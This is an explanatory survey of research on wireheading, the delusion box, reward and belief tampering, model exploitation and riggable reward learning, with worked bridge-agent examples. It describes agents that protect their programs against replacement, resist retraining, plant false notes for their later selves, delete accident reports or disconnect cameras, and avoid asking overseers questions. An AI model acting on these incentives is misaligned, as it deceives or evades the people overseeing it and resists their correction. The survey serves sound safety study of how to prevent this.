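Another difficulty arises if the animal learns. After a month in the dark, it should give darkness a probability much higher than 0.01, and the room will no longer surprise it. The reply therefore needs some expectations that experience doesn't change. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* allows for innate expectations, such as an aversion to dehydration. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (Lundh, 2026), a review of a book on the theory, gives a more recent version of the reply, in which creatures minimize the surprise they expect in the future and will accept some now. A person who enters a dark room therefore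 turns on the light to find out what is in it.

Neither reply helps Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker, which has no innate expectations and wants only to predict correctly. Innate expectations would make it more like the goal-seeker, because it would then try to bring about particular sensations. It would leave the dark room, but it could still use the delusion box. If it expected daylight, for example, it could program the box to show daylight. A desire to resolve uncertainty would make it more like the knowledge-seeker, which has a better reason to avoid the box.

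Defenders of the free-energy principle usually rely on the world to correct a creature's wishful expectations. Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, give the example of someone who expects to be drinking coffee. If there is no coffee in the house, her expectation keeps failing. They accept that her beliefs could in principle fit together perfectly and all be false, as they would if she were a brain in a vat receiving false signals from a scientist. But they set such cases aside. An agent with a delusion box can put itself in much the same position as the brain in a vat, because it can generate the sight of coffee for itself.

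When an agent has no such shortcut, minimizing surprise can produce useful behaviour. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to seek predictable observations in environments that become disorderly if left alone. The agents learned to play the video games *Tetris* and *Doom*, and to keep a simulated human body from falling over, without any reward for the task.

### Why the knowledge-seeker abstains

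The knowledge-seeker tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Its utility is minus the total initial probability of those its history has not ruled out. Suppose a bridge has three girders, each of which may be sound or cracked, and the agent considers all eight combinations equally likely. If it looks at real photographs of all three, only one combination remains, so its utility rises to −1/8. If it instead programs the box to show three sound girders, it rules out nothing and its utility stays at −1.

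In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because it already knows anything it puts into its own observations. He thought, but wasn't sure, that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

Ring and Orseau's argument is narrower than this explanation suggests. They conclude only that an idealized knowledge-seeker, which chooses its actions with full knowledge of its environment, will not use the box "consistently". They expect a knowledge-seeker that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly. Orseau's explanation also assumes that the agent remembers what it has done. If it could plant a message and forget writing it, like the official with the forged diary, it would later mistake the message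 for new information.

#### Static on a screen

The 2011 knowledge-seeker works only if the world contains no randomness, a serious flaw that Orseau acknowledged in the interview. The agent prefers observations it considers improbable, and random noise supplies these without end. It might stare at a detuned television forever, which Orseau said one could well regard as self-delusion.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, fixed this by changing what counts as knowledge. Their agent values an observation by how much it changes the agent's probabilities for the possible environments. If a girder is equally likely to be sound or cracked, the first clear photograph of it is worth one bit to either agent, and a second is worth nothing. Each toss of a coin known to be fair is worth one bit to the older agent but nothing to the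 newer one, because the result doesn't change its probabilities for the environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two measures are equal if all the possible environments are deterministic.

The 2013 agent also avoids inescapable traps, such as a sealed room where nothing ever changes, because it would have nothing more to learn there. A prediction-seeker would do very well in such a room. Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, something a prediction-seeker with a delusion box has no reason to do.

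Aslanides (2017) tested the difference on a ten-by-ten grid using *AIXIjs*, software that runs small approximations of these agents in a web browser. When he put a square that emitted random observations beside the starting point, agents of the older type stayed to watch it and stopped exploring, while the newer type explored normally. He also ran the agents on a grid where the only random element was a dispenser that gave a reward three-quarters of the time. The newer agent, using the better of two learning models, visited an average of 99% of the reachable squares in 200 steps. Two versions of the older agent averaged 87% and 73%.

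With the other model, the older agents settled on the dispenser once they found it, because it was the only source of noise left. They collected more reward there than an agent built to maximize reward, and Aslanides couldn't explain why.

Larger learning systems have the same weakness. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) rewarded agents for encountering things they failed to predict, then added a television to a maze that changed channels at random whenever an agent took a certain action. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents learned to reach the maze's reward consistently if the experiment ran long enough. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the set-up as giving the agent a "remote control". The television is a crude delusion box, since the agent's own action changes what it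 sees.

The natural remedy is to reward improvement in prediction, much as with the 2013 agent, but improvement is hard to measure. In the experiments of *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent rewarded for raw prediction error failed completely when there was noise. An agent rewarded for a simple measure of improvement after each learning step did better, but its final average error was 2.94, worse than the 2.35 of an agent that moved at random. The simple measure sometimes counts luck on a noisy square as learning. The paper's method, which trains a second network as a critic, brought the error below 3.0 more than 21,000 steps sooner.

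Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence because it doesn't deceive itself. This recommendation is narrow, since an agent that wants only knowledge has no reason to keep a bridge standing if it would learn more from the bridge's collapse.

### From reward to survival

So far, these agents have nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, which means it can destroy or replace the program. They compare the four agents with a survival agent, which gets 1 at each step if its original program is intact and 0 otherwise.

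They work out the reward agent's case under simple conditions. Its program can be only the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box return a reward of 0. With the original program, the agent does best by making the box return 1. It therefore gets 1 whenever its program is intact and 0 otherwise. The survival agent is scored the same way, so the two should behave identically.

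Suppose the reward agent plans 100 steps ahead, and at each step there is a 1% chance that somebody permanently replaces its program with the simpleton. With the box on, it expects a total reward of about 63. If it can remove the danger, it expects 100. Nothing else it does in the world affects its total, so it should put all its effort into protecting itself. It can still see threats coming, because it has overwritten only the reward.

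The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker are in a harder position, since they can't watch for threats while the box hides the world. Ring and Orseau think the goal-seeker might first look for a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. If reaching its goal without the box is dangerous, it has another reason to fake success. The prediction-seeker needs information to survive, but gathering information means making wrong predictions. The knowledge-seeker also protects its program, because it needs the program to learn. But it doesn't become a survival agent, because staying intact teaches it nothing by itself.

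A survival agent may also become too cautious to learn. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step, then restores it, whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it will never take that action again, so it will never find out whether the action has become harmless.

The reward agent and the survival agent behave exactly alike only if they are optimal and these simple conditions hold. Ring and Orseau argue that real reward-maximizing agents could behave the same way "under reasonable circumstances", which is plausible if the box already gives them the highest possible reward and only damage could lower it.

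### Tests on a grid

Aslanides also built a small grid demonstration of wireheading, with an ordinary dispenser that gives a reward of 100 and a square that changes the agent's sensors. After the agent visits the square, every reward registers as about 10<sup>16</sup>, close to the largest whole number the software can handle reliably. An agent that maximizes reward does best by visiting the square.

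Majha and colleagues adapted this software to test part of their list of six things that an agent might corrupt. They argue that what an agent has reason to corrupt depends on what its reward is computed from. In every design the agent may gain by altering the reward signal or the function that computes it, and in some designs it may also gain by altering other things on the list.

| What the reward is computed from | Further targets | Tested on the grid? |
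|---|---|---|
| The true state of the world | None | Yes |
| The agent's observations | The observations, or the mapping from the world to them | Yes |
| The agent's beliefs | The stored belief, or the routine that updates it | No |

In the observation tests, one special square made every later observation show gold all around the agent. Another changed the observation function so that every location appeared to contain gold. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the chance to alter their observations, but those that planned far enough ahead took it consistently.

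These runs are more useful as illustrations than as evidence about what real systems will do. The agents knew the grid's layout from the start, except for the dispenser's location, and the researchers had put the means of tampering on a square the agents could reach. A real agent would first have to discover that it could change its sensors.

The untested case is a cleaning robot rewarded for believing that the room is tidy. Designers might choose this reward because a robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt can do well by closing its eyes. Closing its eyes doesn't help a robot rewarded for its beliefs, because if it updates them properly, it won't conclude that the dirt has gone. But it still has an incentive to edit the belief.

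Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether perfect Bayesian updating would remove this incentive. Such updating leaves the robot no choice about what to conclude from the evidence, but it doesn't stop the robot from overwriting that conclusion if it has access to its own memory. If the robot judges plans by the reward its later beliefs will produce, it has a reason to overwrite those beliefs even if it reasons perfectly beforehand.

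## Planning agents and the difference between present and future beliefs

To stop an agent from faking its observations, a designer can try to make it care about the state of the world rather than what it observes. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed that the agent first learn a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, then compute its utility from the state of the world according to that model.

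Hibbard explained the idea with his dogs. He couldn't see them but was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He therefore judged that they were reasonably happy without observing them. Since he wants the dogs themselves to be well, he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would stop him from knowing how they are.

In symbols, let h be the agent's history, q the model that best explains it, and z a sequence of hidden states that the world may have gone through. The utility of the history is

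u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

where the sum runs over all possible sequences z. If the bridge agent's photographs leave a 0.2 chance of a crack and the bridge is open, its utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. The agent can't improve this figure by taping a picture of a sound girder over the lens, because its history includes the taping.

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, an agent essentially has to predict the setting of a switch. The switch keeps its setting for four steps, then takes a new one at random. The agent earns 1 each time it predicts the setting correctly. If it watches the switch, it knows the answer on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.875. It can also replace the reading with one of its own choosing, but it leaves the reading alone because it would then have to guess every time and would average only 0.5.

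The agent in this example watches the switch only because it is uncertain. Hibbard notes that in a world without chance, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs observations, so it would lose nothing by blinding itself. He also acknowledges that two examples don't prove anything about a broad class of agents. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so she can only describe what the agent should look for, such as a named person and his health, and the agent may find nothing in its model that fits.

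Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares the temptation to self-delude with drug addiction. He can predict that if he became addicted to methamphetamine, he would stop valuing his health and his wife. He values them now, so he has a reason to avoid the drug. He grants that this protection requires an accurate model, but thinks an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

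Hibbard proved that, under some standard assumptions, an agent will not swap its utility function for one that is easier to satisfy, because it judges the swap by its current function. Hibbard argues that the same reasoning does not stop an agent from adopting a better predictive model, because agents learn better models by looking back over their history, not by using the old model to forecast the benefits of a new one.

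### When the utility function covers the sensors

An agent's sensors are part of the world it models. Everitt and Hutter (2016) pointed out in an appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that a utility function can therefore be about the world and still favour self-delusion.

In one model, the state of the world consists of an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion function, which turns the true reward into the reward that the agent receives. If utility depends only on the inner state, the delusion function does not affect it. A chess agent that wants a winning position on the board gains nothing from a false report that it has won. But a designer could also define utility as the reward the agent receives. This is also a function of the state of the world, and the agent maximizes it by making the delusion function always return the highest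 reward.

In the bridge case, "the girder is sound" and "the camera is sending a picture of a sound girder" are both claims about the modelled world. An agent whose utility depends on the second claim will tape a picture over the lens.

Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that his utility functions differ in spirit from those that depend only on the inner state. They replied that both kinds seem to be protected for similar reasons. Either way, the designer has to keep the sensors out of the utility function. This may be hard when the agent has learned its own model because, as Everitt and Hutter later observed, such a model may not clearly separate the state of the sensors from the rest of the world.

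A small mistake here does limited damage. The 2016 appendix proves that if tampering with the sensors never changes utility by more than ε, it never changes the value of a plan by more than ε either. If the bridge agent could gain at most 1 from a faked picture, it would not give up the 10 it gets from opening a sound bridge. The problem is worse for an agent that has to learn its utility function from rewards, because the utility function "whatever reward I receive" fits every reward it could get.

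### Scoring a plan by present or later beliefs

An agent's beliefs are part of the world, so an agent whose reward is based on its beliefs might simply change them. In the August 2019 version of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and Hutter concluded that none of the agents they considered would have an incentive to tamper with its beliefs.

Their example is a robot that gets reward for bringing diamonds to a goal area. It can make its later self believe there are more diamonds there either by bringing some or by altering only the belief. But the robot chooses today's action using today's beliefs, and that action can alter only the beliefs it will hold later. If its model is accurate, it predicts that tampering will leave fewer diamonds in the goal area than gathering them would, so it gathers diamonds.

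Such an agent plans as follows:

1. It infers the current state of the world from its history.
2. For each plan, it predicts the states that will follow.
3. It adds up the rewards for those states.
4. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest total.

In a footnote, Everitt and Hutter explain how to build an agent that does want to tamper. In step 2, this agent predicts its own future "mental states" instead of future states of the world. In step 3, it works out what it will believe about the world in each mental state and assigns rewards to those beliefs. Nothing else changes, so the agent can be as well informed as the diamond gatherer and as good at planning. It foresees that tampering will make its later beliefs false, but still gives the plan a high score.

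Suppose Monday's photographs show a crack and the bridge agent has written "cracked" in its note. Before the session ends, the agent considers changing the word to "sound", knowing that the agent in Friday's session will trust the note. As before, opening a sound bridge is worth 10, opening a cracked one is worth −100, and closing the bridge is worth 0.

| Plan | What happens on Friday | What Friday's session believes | Present-belief score | Future-belief score |
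|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave "cracked" | The bridge closes | The girder is cracked and the bridge is closed | 0 | 0 |
| Change it to "sound" | A cracked bridge opens | The girder is sound and the bridge is open | −100 | 10 |

With present-belief scoring, the agent leaves the note alone. With future-belief scoring, it plants the false one.

#### Plans on which the rules agree

The two rules give the same score to any plan under which the later self shares the agent's aims and learns only by updating correctly on evidence. This is because, by a basic law of probability, what the agent expects now equals the average of what it would expect after each possible observation, weighted by the probability of that observation.

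Before it looks at Monday's photographs, the bridge agent puts the chance of a crack at 0.2. If it plans to write an honest note, present-belief scoring gives 8. Future-belief scoring also gives 8, because Friday's session has a 0.8 chance of believing it has opened a sound bridge and a 0.2 chance of believing it has closed a cracked one. If the agent plans to write "sound" whatever it sees, present-belief scoring gives −12 and future-belief scoring gives 10.

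A designer therefore can't tell which rule an agent uses by watching it in a setting where it can't tamper, because it will make the same choices under both rules. The difference appears only once the agent can edit its notes or sensors and knows that it can.

#### When the later self finds out

A future-belief score also depends on when the agent's later beliefs are counted. The agent may learn during Friday's session that the girder has failed. If the score counts only the beliefs it holds after learning this, the planted note scores −100 under both rules.

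Let c be the chance that Friday's session learns the truth before its beliefs count. The planted note then has a future-belief score of 10(1 − c) − 100c, or 10 − 110c, which is above 0 only if c is less than 1/11. An agent that uses future-belief scoring therefore also has a reason to delete accident reports or disconnect the camera, since the reports or the camera could reveal the truth to its later self.

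An agent that uses present-belief scoring may still tamper if its utility function rewards confidence, like a person who knowingly enters Nozick's tank. The agent in Everitt and Hutter's footnote could be described this way, since it could be making accurate present forecasts but valuing only its future mental states. Its designer has made much the same mistake as someone who defines utility in terms of the camera's picture.

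### Drawing the memory in a diagram

Everitt and Hutter check their argument with a causal influence diagram, which shows what an agent can affect and what it knows when it acts. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for utility or reward, and circles for all other variables. An arrow into a circle or diamond means one variable may influence another. An arrow into a square means the agent knows the variable at the arrow's tail when it decides.

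For the bridge agent, the part of the diagram that involves the note is a single chain:

Monday's action → note → Friday's action → bridge → utility

In these diagrams, an agent can gain by influencing a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its utility. If every path from the variable to utility passes through the agent's later actions, the agent can gain only by making the variable more informative.

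The note lies on a path from Monday's action to utility, so the agent may have a reason to influence it. But the path continues through Friday's action, so the note is useful only if it helps Friday's session choose. The agent therefore has a reason to make the note informative and no reason to falsify it. Everitt and Hutter draw the same chain with a general memory in place of the note and reach the same conclusion.

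The diagram also shows that the argument would fail if the note could affect utility other than through the agent's own actions. If the city pays a bonus for each note that lists a bridge as sound, an arrow runs directly from the note to utility, and the agent can gain from the wording alone. If a city engineer reads the note and acts on it, another path runs through her action. Kavka's toxin puzzle contains a similar path, since the billionaire pays according to what the brain scanner shows.

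A missing path proves that there is no incentive, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. For example, Friday's session might ignore the note because it has other information.

Everitt and Hutter used memory as a stand-in for belief. The diagram already represents what the agent believes about its environment, so showing that the agent can change those beliefs would have required putting a copy of the diagram inside itself. They acknowledge that the memory node covers many kinds of belief tampering but not all. It doesn't cover an agent that keeps its memories intact but changes how it interprets them.

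### A later session with other aims

The rule about informative memories applies only if the agent will have the same goals when it chooses the later action. Suppose instead that Friday's session is under pressure to keep traffic moving and values opening a sound bridge at 50, while Monday's session values it at 10. Both value opening a cracked bridge at −100.

If the photographs leave a 0.2 chance of a crack and Monday's session reports this honestly, Friday's session expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 from opening the bridge, so it does. By Monday's standards, opening the bridge is worth −12. Monday's session does better by writing "cracked", because Friday's session then closes the bridge, which is worth 0.

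Although Monday's session uses present-belief scoring here and its utility depends only on the bridge, it still gains 12 by planting a false note. This is the economists' case of a person who misleads her later self, except that Monday's session exaggerates the bad news instead of hiding it.

The 2019 claim that none of the paper's agents has an incentive to tamper with its beliefs therefore seems too broad. Some of those agents expect their reward functions to change and take this into account when they plan. If such an agent can't prevent the change, it may be able to limit the effects by giving its later self false information.

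### Changes to the predictive model

Everitt and Hutter revised the paper in 2021 with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna. They replaced the general claim with two narrower ones about whether an agent whose reward depends on its belief states would interfere with its predictive model.

When Monday's session plans, it forecasts the beliefs its own predictive model would reach as events unfold, rather than using the belief Friday's session will actually have. If it plants a false note, its own model accounts for the planting, so the plan earns no reward for a sound girder.

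But two predictive models may encode the same belief differently. One may encode 90% confidence that the girder is sound as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the reward function treats the first number as the probability that the girder is sound, and retraining then reverses the order of the two numbers. Friday's session would now get the most reward when it believes the girder is cracked, so it would work against Monday's aims even though the bridge has not changed.

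An agent that foresees this may have an incentive to preserve its predictive model, though it could also update the reward function to match the new model. Everitt and his co-authors call such agents "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, a change in an agent's aims over time. A TI-considering agent has no incentive to deceive itself, but it may resist retraining that its designers intend as an improvement.

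A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its present model would guide everything it does later. Future models have no effect within its plans, so it has no reason to protect or change its predictive model. Designers can retrain such an agent without resistance, but it won't protect its model from damage. It may also plan badly because it ignores how retraining will change its behavior. For example, it could start a long repair that depends on Friday's session finishing the work, even if the retrained Friday session will abandon it.

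Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the city engineer can inspect the agent's forecasts and uses them to decide which lorries may cross, the model isn't private. The agent might then alter its forecasts to influence her.

The reward function also has to interpret the belief states correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent may look for ways to get into those states. The reward function can reward the right thing only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done, since a belief state can't contain information that is missing from the history.

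### Agents that learn without forecasting

All the agents in the 2019 argument are model-based, meaning they choose actions by predicting what will happen. A model-free agent instead learns from experience how much reward tends to follow each action, without representing what the action does to the world. Everitt and Hutter mention in another footnote that belief tampering may be more subtle for model-free agents, and they leave the question open.

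One complication is that many model-free methods adjust their estimate of an action's value towards whatever the agent expects at the next step, without waiting for the final result. If the agent reads "sound" in Friday's session and expects 10, the method credits Monday's edit with 10, even if the girder is cracked. Early in training, this has much the same effect as future-belief scoring.

Experience can correct the mistake if the agent's reward depends on the real bridge. Suppose Monday's session always writes "sound" and Friday's session always opens the bridge. Some of those bridges are cracked, so the reward Friday's session expects after reading "sound" falls towards the true average of −12, and training stops crediting Monday's edit. But if the reward comes from Friday's own report of how things are going, training does not lower the estimate.

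Model-free methods also differ in how they treat changes in later behaviour. The 2021 paper cites two analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA may be naturally TI-considering, while Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring. SARSA estimates an action's value based on what the agent will actually do next, whereas Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best next action. Both analyses deal with agents whose actions somebody interrupts or modifies, so it is unclear how far they apply to an agent that edits its own memory.

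### Plans that exploit a faulty model

Scoring plans by its present beliefs protects an agent from bad plans only if those beliefs are accurate. A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted score, which may be high only because the planner's model is wrong about that plan. Researchers call this model exploitation.

In a well-known early case, Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018) trained an agent inside what they called its own dream. The task was a version of the video game *Doom* in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. A neural network learned to predict how the game would continue, including whether the player would die in the next frame. A controller then practised entirely inside the predicted game.

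*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), another account of the same work, reports that the controller survived an average of 918 time steps in the predicted game. But controllers could also exploit the network's mistakes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent in this position as optimizing against a neural network's quirks. Ha and Schmidhuber found that making the predictions more random helped prevent this, and that agents that did well in the more random games generally did better in the normal setting too.

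Everitt and Hutter consider whether model exploitation conflicts with their claim that planning agents don't tamper with their beliefs. They think it doesn't, because the claim is about the whole system, including the world model. Someone who describes model exploitation is treating only the controller as the agent and the world model as part of its environment. They add that model exploitation may be fairly benign, because an agent that fools its own model usually becomes ineffective.

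An ineffective agent can still do harm. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving. This is better evidence that a wrong model is dangerous than that a planner seeks out errors in its model, but either problem could lead the bridge agent to open a cracked bridge.

#### How common exploitable errors are

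*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another that would do better in the real world. The paper proves that if an agent can vary its policy continuously, any model whose ranking of policies differs at all from their real-world ranking is exploitable, except in trivial cases where every policy is equally good. This also holds if the agent considers only policies that are close to optimal.

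The theorem applies to worlds with finitely many states and actions, and many of these reversals may be too small to matter. The paper therefore also works out how far ahead an agent can plan without a large one. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state. A reversal counts as large if the model prefers one policy by more than ε while the other is really better by more than ε. None can occur if the planning horizon is no longer than

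H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The horizon H here is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. If ε is 1, H is 11 steps when δ is 0.01 and 101 steps when δ is 0.0001, so making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about ninefold.

Short planning horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between the returns a planner predicted and those it obtained on a simulated task called Acrobot Swingup, over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The paper suggests that this is probably because the planner looks only a short way ahead, and that replanning at every step may also help. It also recommends using several models, which can show where the predictions are uncertain.

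#### Repairing the model

The usual remedy is to penalize plans that enter situations where the model is uncertain, but this also discourages useful exploration. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead try to correct the model by having people compare imagined sequences of events. In one example, an agent in a maze reaches its goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while the valid route takes seven. A person who judges which sequence performs the task better may pick the shortcut and so reinforce the error. The researchers therefore propose asking people which sequence is more realistic.

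They tested the method on models of small mazes, using 1,600 comparisons concentrated where the model was least certain. In 10-by-10 mazes, the share of moves the model predicted correctly rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when they chose comparisons without regard to uncertainty. The method is much less practical for building a model from scratch, because it took about a million comparisons to match what a model could learn from 1,000 observed moves.

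#### Mistaking the note for a cause

A faulty model could also lead the bridge agent to tamper with its notes, even if it uses present-belief scoring and cares only about the bridge. Suppose it learned its model only from weeks when its notes were accurate. Whenever the photographs showed a sound girder, the note read "sound", and the bridge stayed up. The agent can't determine from these records whether the girder or the word kept the bridge up.

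If the agent settles on the word, it will predict that changing "cracked" to "sound" leads to an open, safe bridge, and it will give the edit a score of 10, just as future-belief scoring would. More accurate notes can't correct this, because the word will still match the girder's condition. The agent would have to see what happens after a false note, or its designer would have to build into the model that writing a word in a file doesn't change the steel.

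## Agents that can choose the evidence about their own goals

An agent can have an accurate model of the world and still not know which outcomes its designers want. If the designers can't write down a utility function, they may have the agent learn one from people's answers, corrections or rewards while it works. The agent then has some control over this evidence, and it may gain by steering it towards a goal that is easy to satisfy.

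Suppose the bridge agent thinks the city is equally likely to want traffic or safety put first. If it pursues the goal the city wants, it scores 10 for traffic or 1 for safety. If it pursues the wrong goal, it scores 0. Before it starts, it can ask either the city clerk or the traffic manager, but not both. The clerk always gives the right answer. The manager says "traffic" nine times in ten when the city wants traffic first, and six times in ten when it wants safety first.

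| Whom the agent asks | Score it expects if it believes any answer | Score it then gets by the city's real goal | Score if it allows for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| City clerk | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Traffic manager | 7.75 | 4.7 | 5 |

An agent that believes whatever answer it gets will ask the manager, because he says "traffic" three-quarters of the time and the agent then expects to score 10. It does worse on the city's real goal than if it had asked the clerk. An agent that allows for the manager's bias prefers to ask the clerk, because it would pursue traffic whatever the manager said and so gains nothing from his answer.

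### Why a consistent Bayesian can't steer its beliefs

If the agent allows for the bias, its belief that the city wants to put traffic first rises from 0.5 to 0.6 when it hears "traffic" and falls to 0.2 when it hears "safety". It expects to hear "traffic" with probability 0.75 and "safety" with probability 0.25, so its expected later belief is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as its present belief.

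Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives a short proof that this always holds. For a hypothesis h and an observation o that may or may not occur,

P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not o) × P(not o) = P(h and o) + P(h and not o) = P(h)

The left side is the agent's expected later belief in h, and the right side is its present belief. Armstrong compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, roughly that someone who knows her later probabilities should adopt them now. He calls the corresponding requirement for beliefs about goals "conservation of expected ethics". In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) defends a related principle for desires, that a rational person can't foresee regretting her decision.

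The proof works only if the agent uses the same probabilities to forecast an answer and to interpret it. An agent violates this condition if it treats the manager as always right when it interprets his answer, but not when it forecasts it. Because it knows his habits, it forecasts a 0.75 probability that he will say "traffic". If he were always right, that probability would be only 0.5. The agent therefore expects that asking him will, on average, raise its belief in the traffic goal from 0.5 to 0.75.

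*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) explains how designers can create this mismatch by accident. Building the goal-learning component separately from the planner is convenient, but the planner's model may then represent some feedback as misleading while the goal-learning component treats it as accurate.

The same mismatch can make an agent avoid a question. Armstrong imagines an agent that is evenly split on whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It has worked out that its programmer, if asked, will say that cake is right. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay evenly split, cause three deaths and score half of 3, or 1.5, so it doesn't ask. A consistent Bayesian would have changed its mind as soon as it could predict the answer.

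### Acting against every candidate goal

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as riggable if the agent's choice of plan can change its expected goal. The expected goal is the average of the candidate reward functions, each weighted by the probability that the agent will adopt it.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker gives her a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and becoming a doctor gives her a reward of 1 if medicine is. She already knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", so she can choose her own goal by choosing which parent to ask. Now suppose that asking her mother reduces her reward by 1, whichever career is right.

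| Whom she asks | Score if banking is right | Score if medicine is right | Score by the career the parent names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking her father is better by either standard, but she asks her mother, because she compares the 9 she would get as a banker with the 1 she would get as a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent never makes this kind of sacrifice if its learning process is unriggable and it plans optimally. If the process is riggable, replacing the original candidate goals with at least one other set would lead the agent to choose a plan that is certain to be worse by every goal in that set. An agent with a riggable process may therefore behave well with one set of goals and badly with another.

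### Treating reward as evidence

In 2016, Everitt and Hutter proposed a constraint that stops an agent from steering its evidence in this way. In their scheme, value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function rather than trying to maximize reward for its own sake. The true reward equals the utility of the world's current state, but a delusion function may change it before it reaches the agent, as in the chess model described earlier.

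The agent assigns two probabilities to each reward r in a given state. B(r) is the probability that it will receive r, allowing for any tampering. C(r) is the probability of r implied by its beliefs about the true utility function, assuming no tampering. The agent may take an action only if B(r) and C(r) are equal for every reward in every state the action might lead to.

Suppose a chess-playing agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses on purpose and jams its sensor at 1, the reward will fit only the second possibility, so the agent will become certain that losing is good and will score 1. Without the constraint, it prefers this to a neutral position. Everitt and Hutter show that an unconstrained agent of this kind ranks actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does.

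The constraint forbids the trick because the agent predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, while its beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of only 1/3. Losing with an accurate sensor has an expected value of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

The main theorem says that the value of any permitted action a is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(u) × u(s)

where the sum runs over states s and candidate utility functions u, and P(u) is the agent's present belief that u is the true one. The reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by corrupting it. The proof has three steps.

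1. When the agent receives r, it multiplies its probability for each u by the probability that u gave to r, then divides by C(r).
2. Before it acts, it averages these later probabilities over the possible rewards, weighting each by B(r).
3. For a permitted action, B(r) equals C(r), so they cancel. The agent's expected later belief in each u is then the same as its present belief.

The agent can still learn from the reward it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge, where someone who decides to look shouldn't become more confident that there is milk inside until they see it.

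The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that at least one action passes the test, and that B(r) and C(r) agree whenever nobody has tampered with the reward. To conclude that the agent will also learn the true utility function, Everitt and Hutter assume that the reward stays accurate unless the agent deliberately corrupts it. The designer doesn't have to list which actions count as tampering. Some harmless tampering, such as jamming the sensor at 0 in a neutral position, still passes the test.

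They tested the constraint in a toy world with 20 states, which combined five situations with four conditions of the reward sensor: accurate, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. There were ten candidate utility functions, and the agent could go directly to any state. A reward maximizer always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent based its beliefs about utility on two states known to be free of tampering, and under most settings the constraint let it move only to states with an accurate sensor. The agent already knew how its world worked, so the test doesn't show how the constraint would perform in an agent that has to learn this over many steps.

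Everitt and Hutter reject dropping the constraint and scoring every plan by the agent's present beliefs about its goal, though this might seem simpler. Learning more about the goal would change the utility function the agent maximizes, so the agent would have a reason to avoid learning. Armstrong's cake example shows the problem. Suppose the agent can't predict the programmer's answer. If it asks, it will either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Its present values are evenly split, so it scores these outcomes at 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1. Not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it instead judged each outcome by the answer that led to it, asking would be worth the average of 1 and 3, which is 2.

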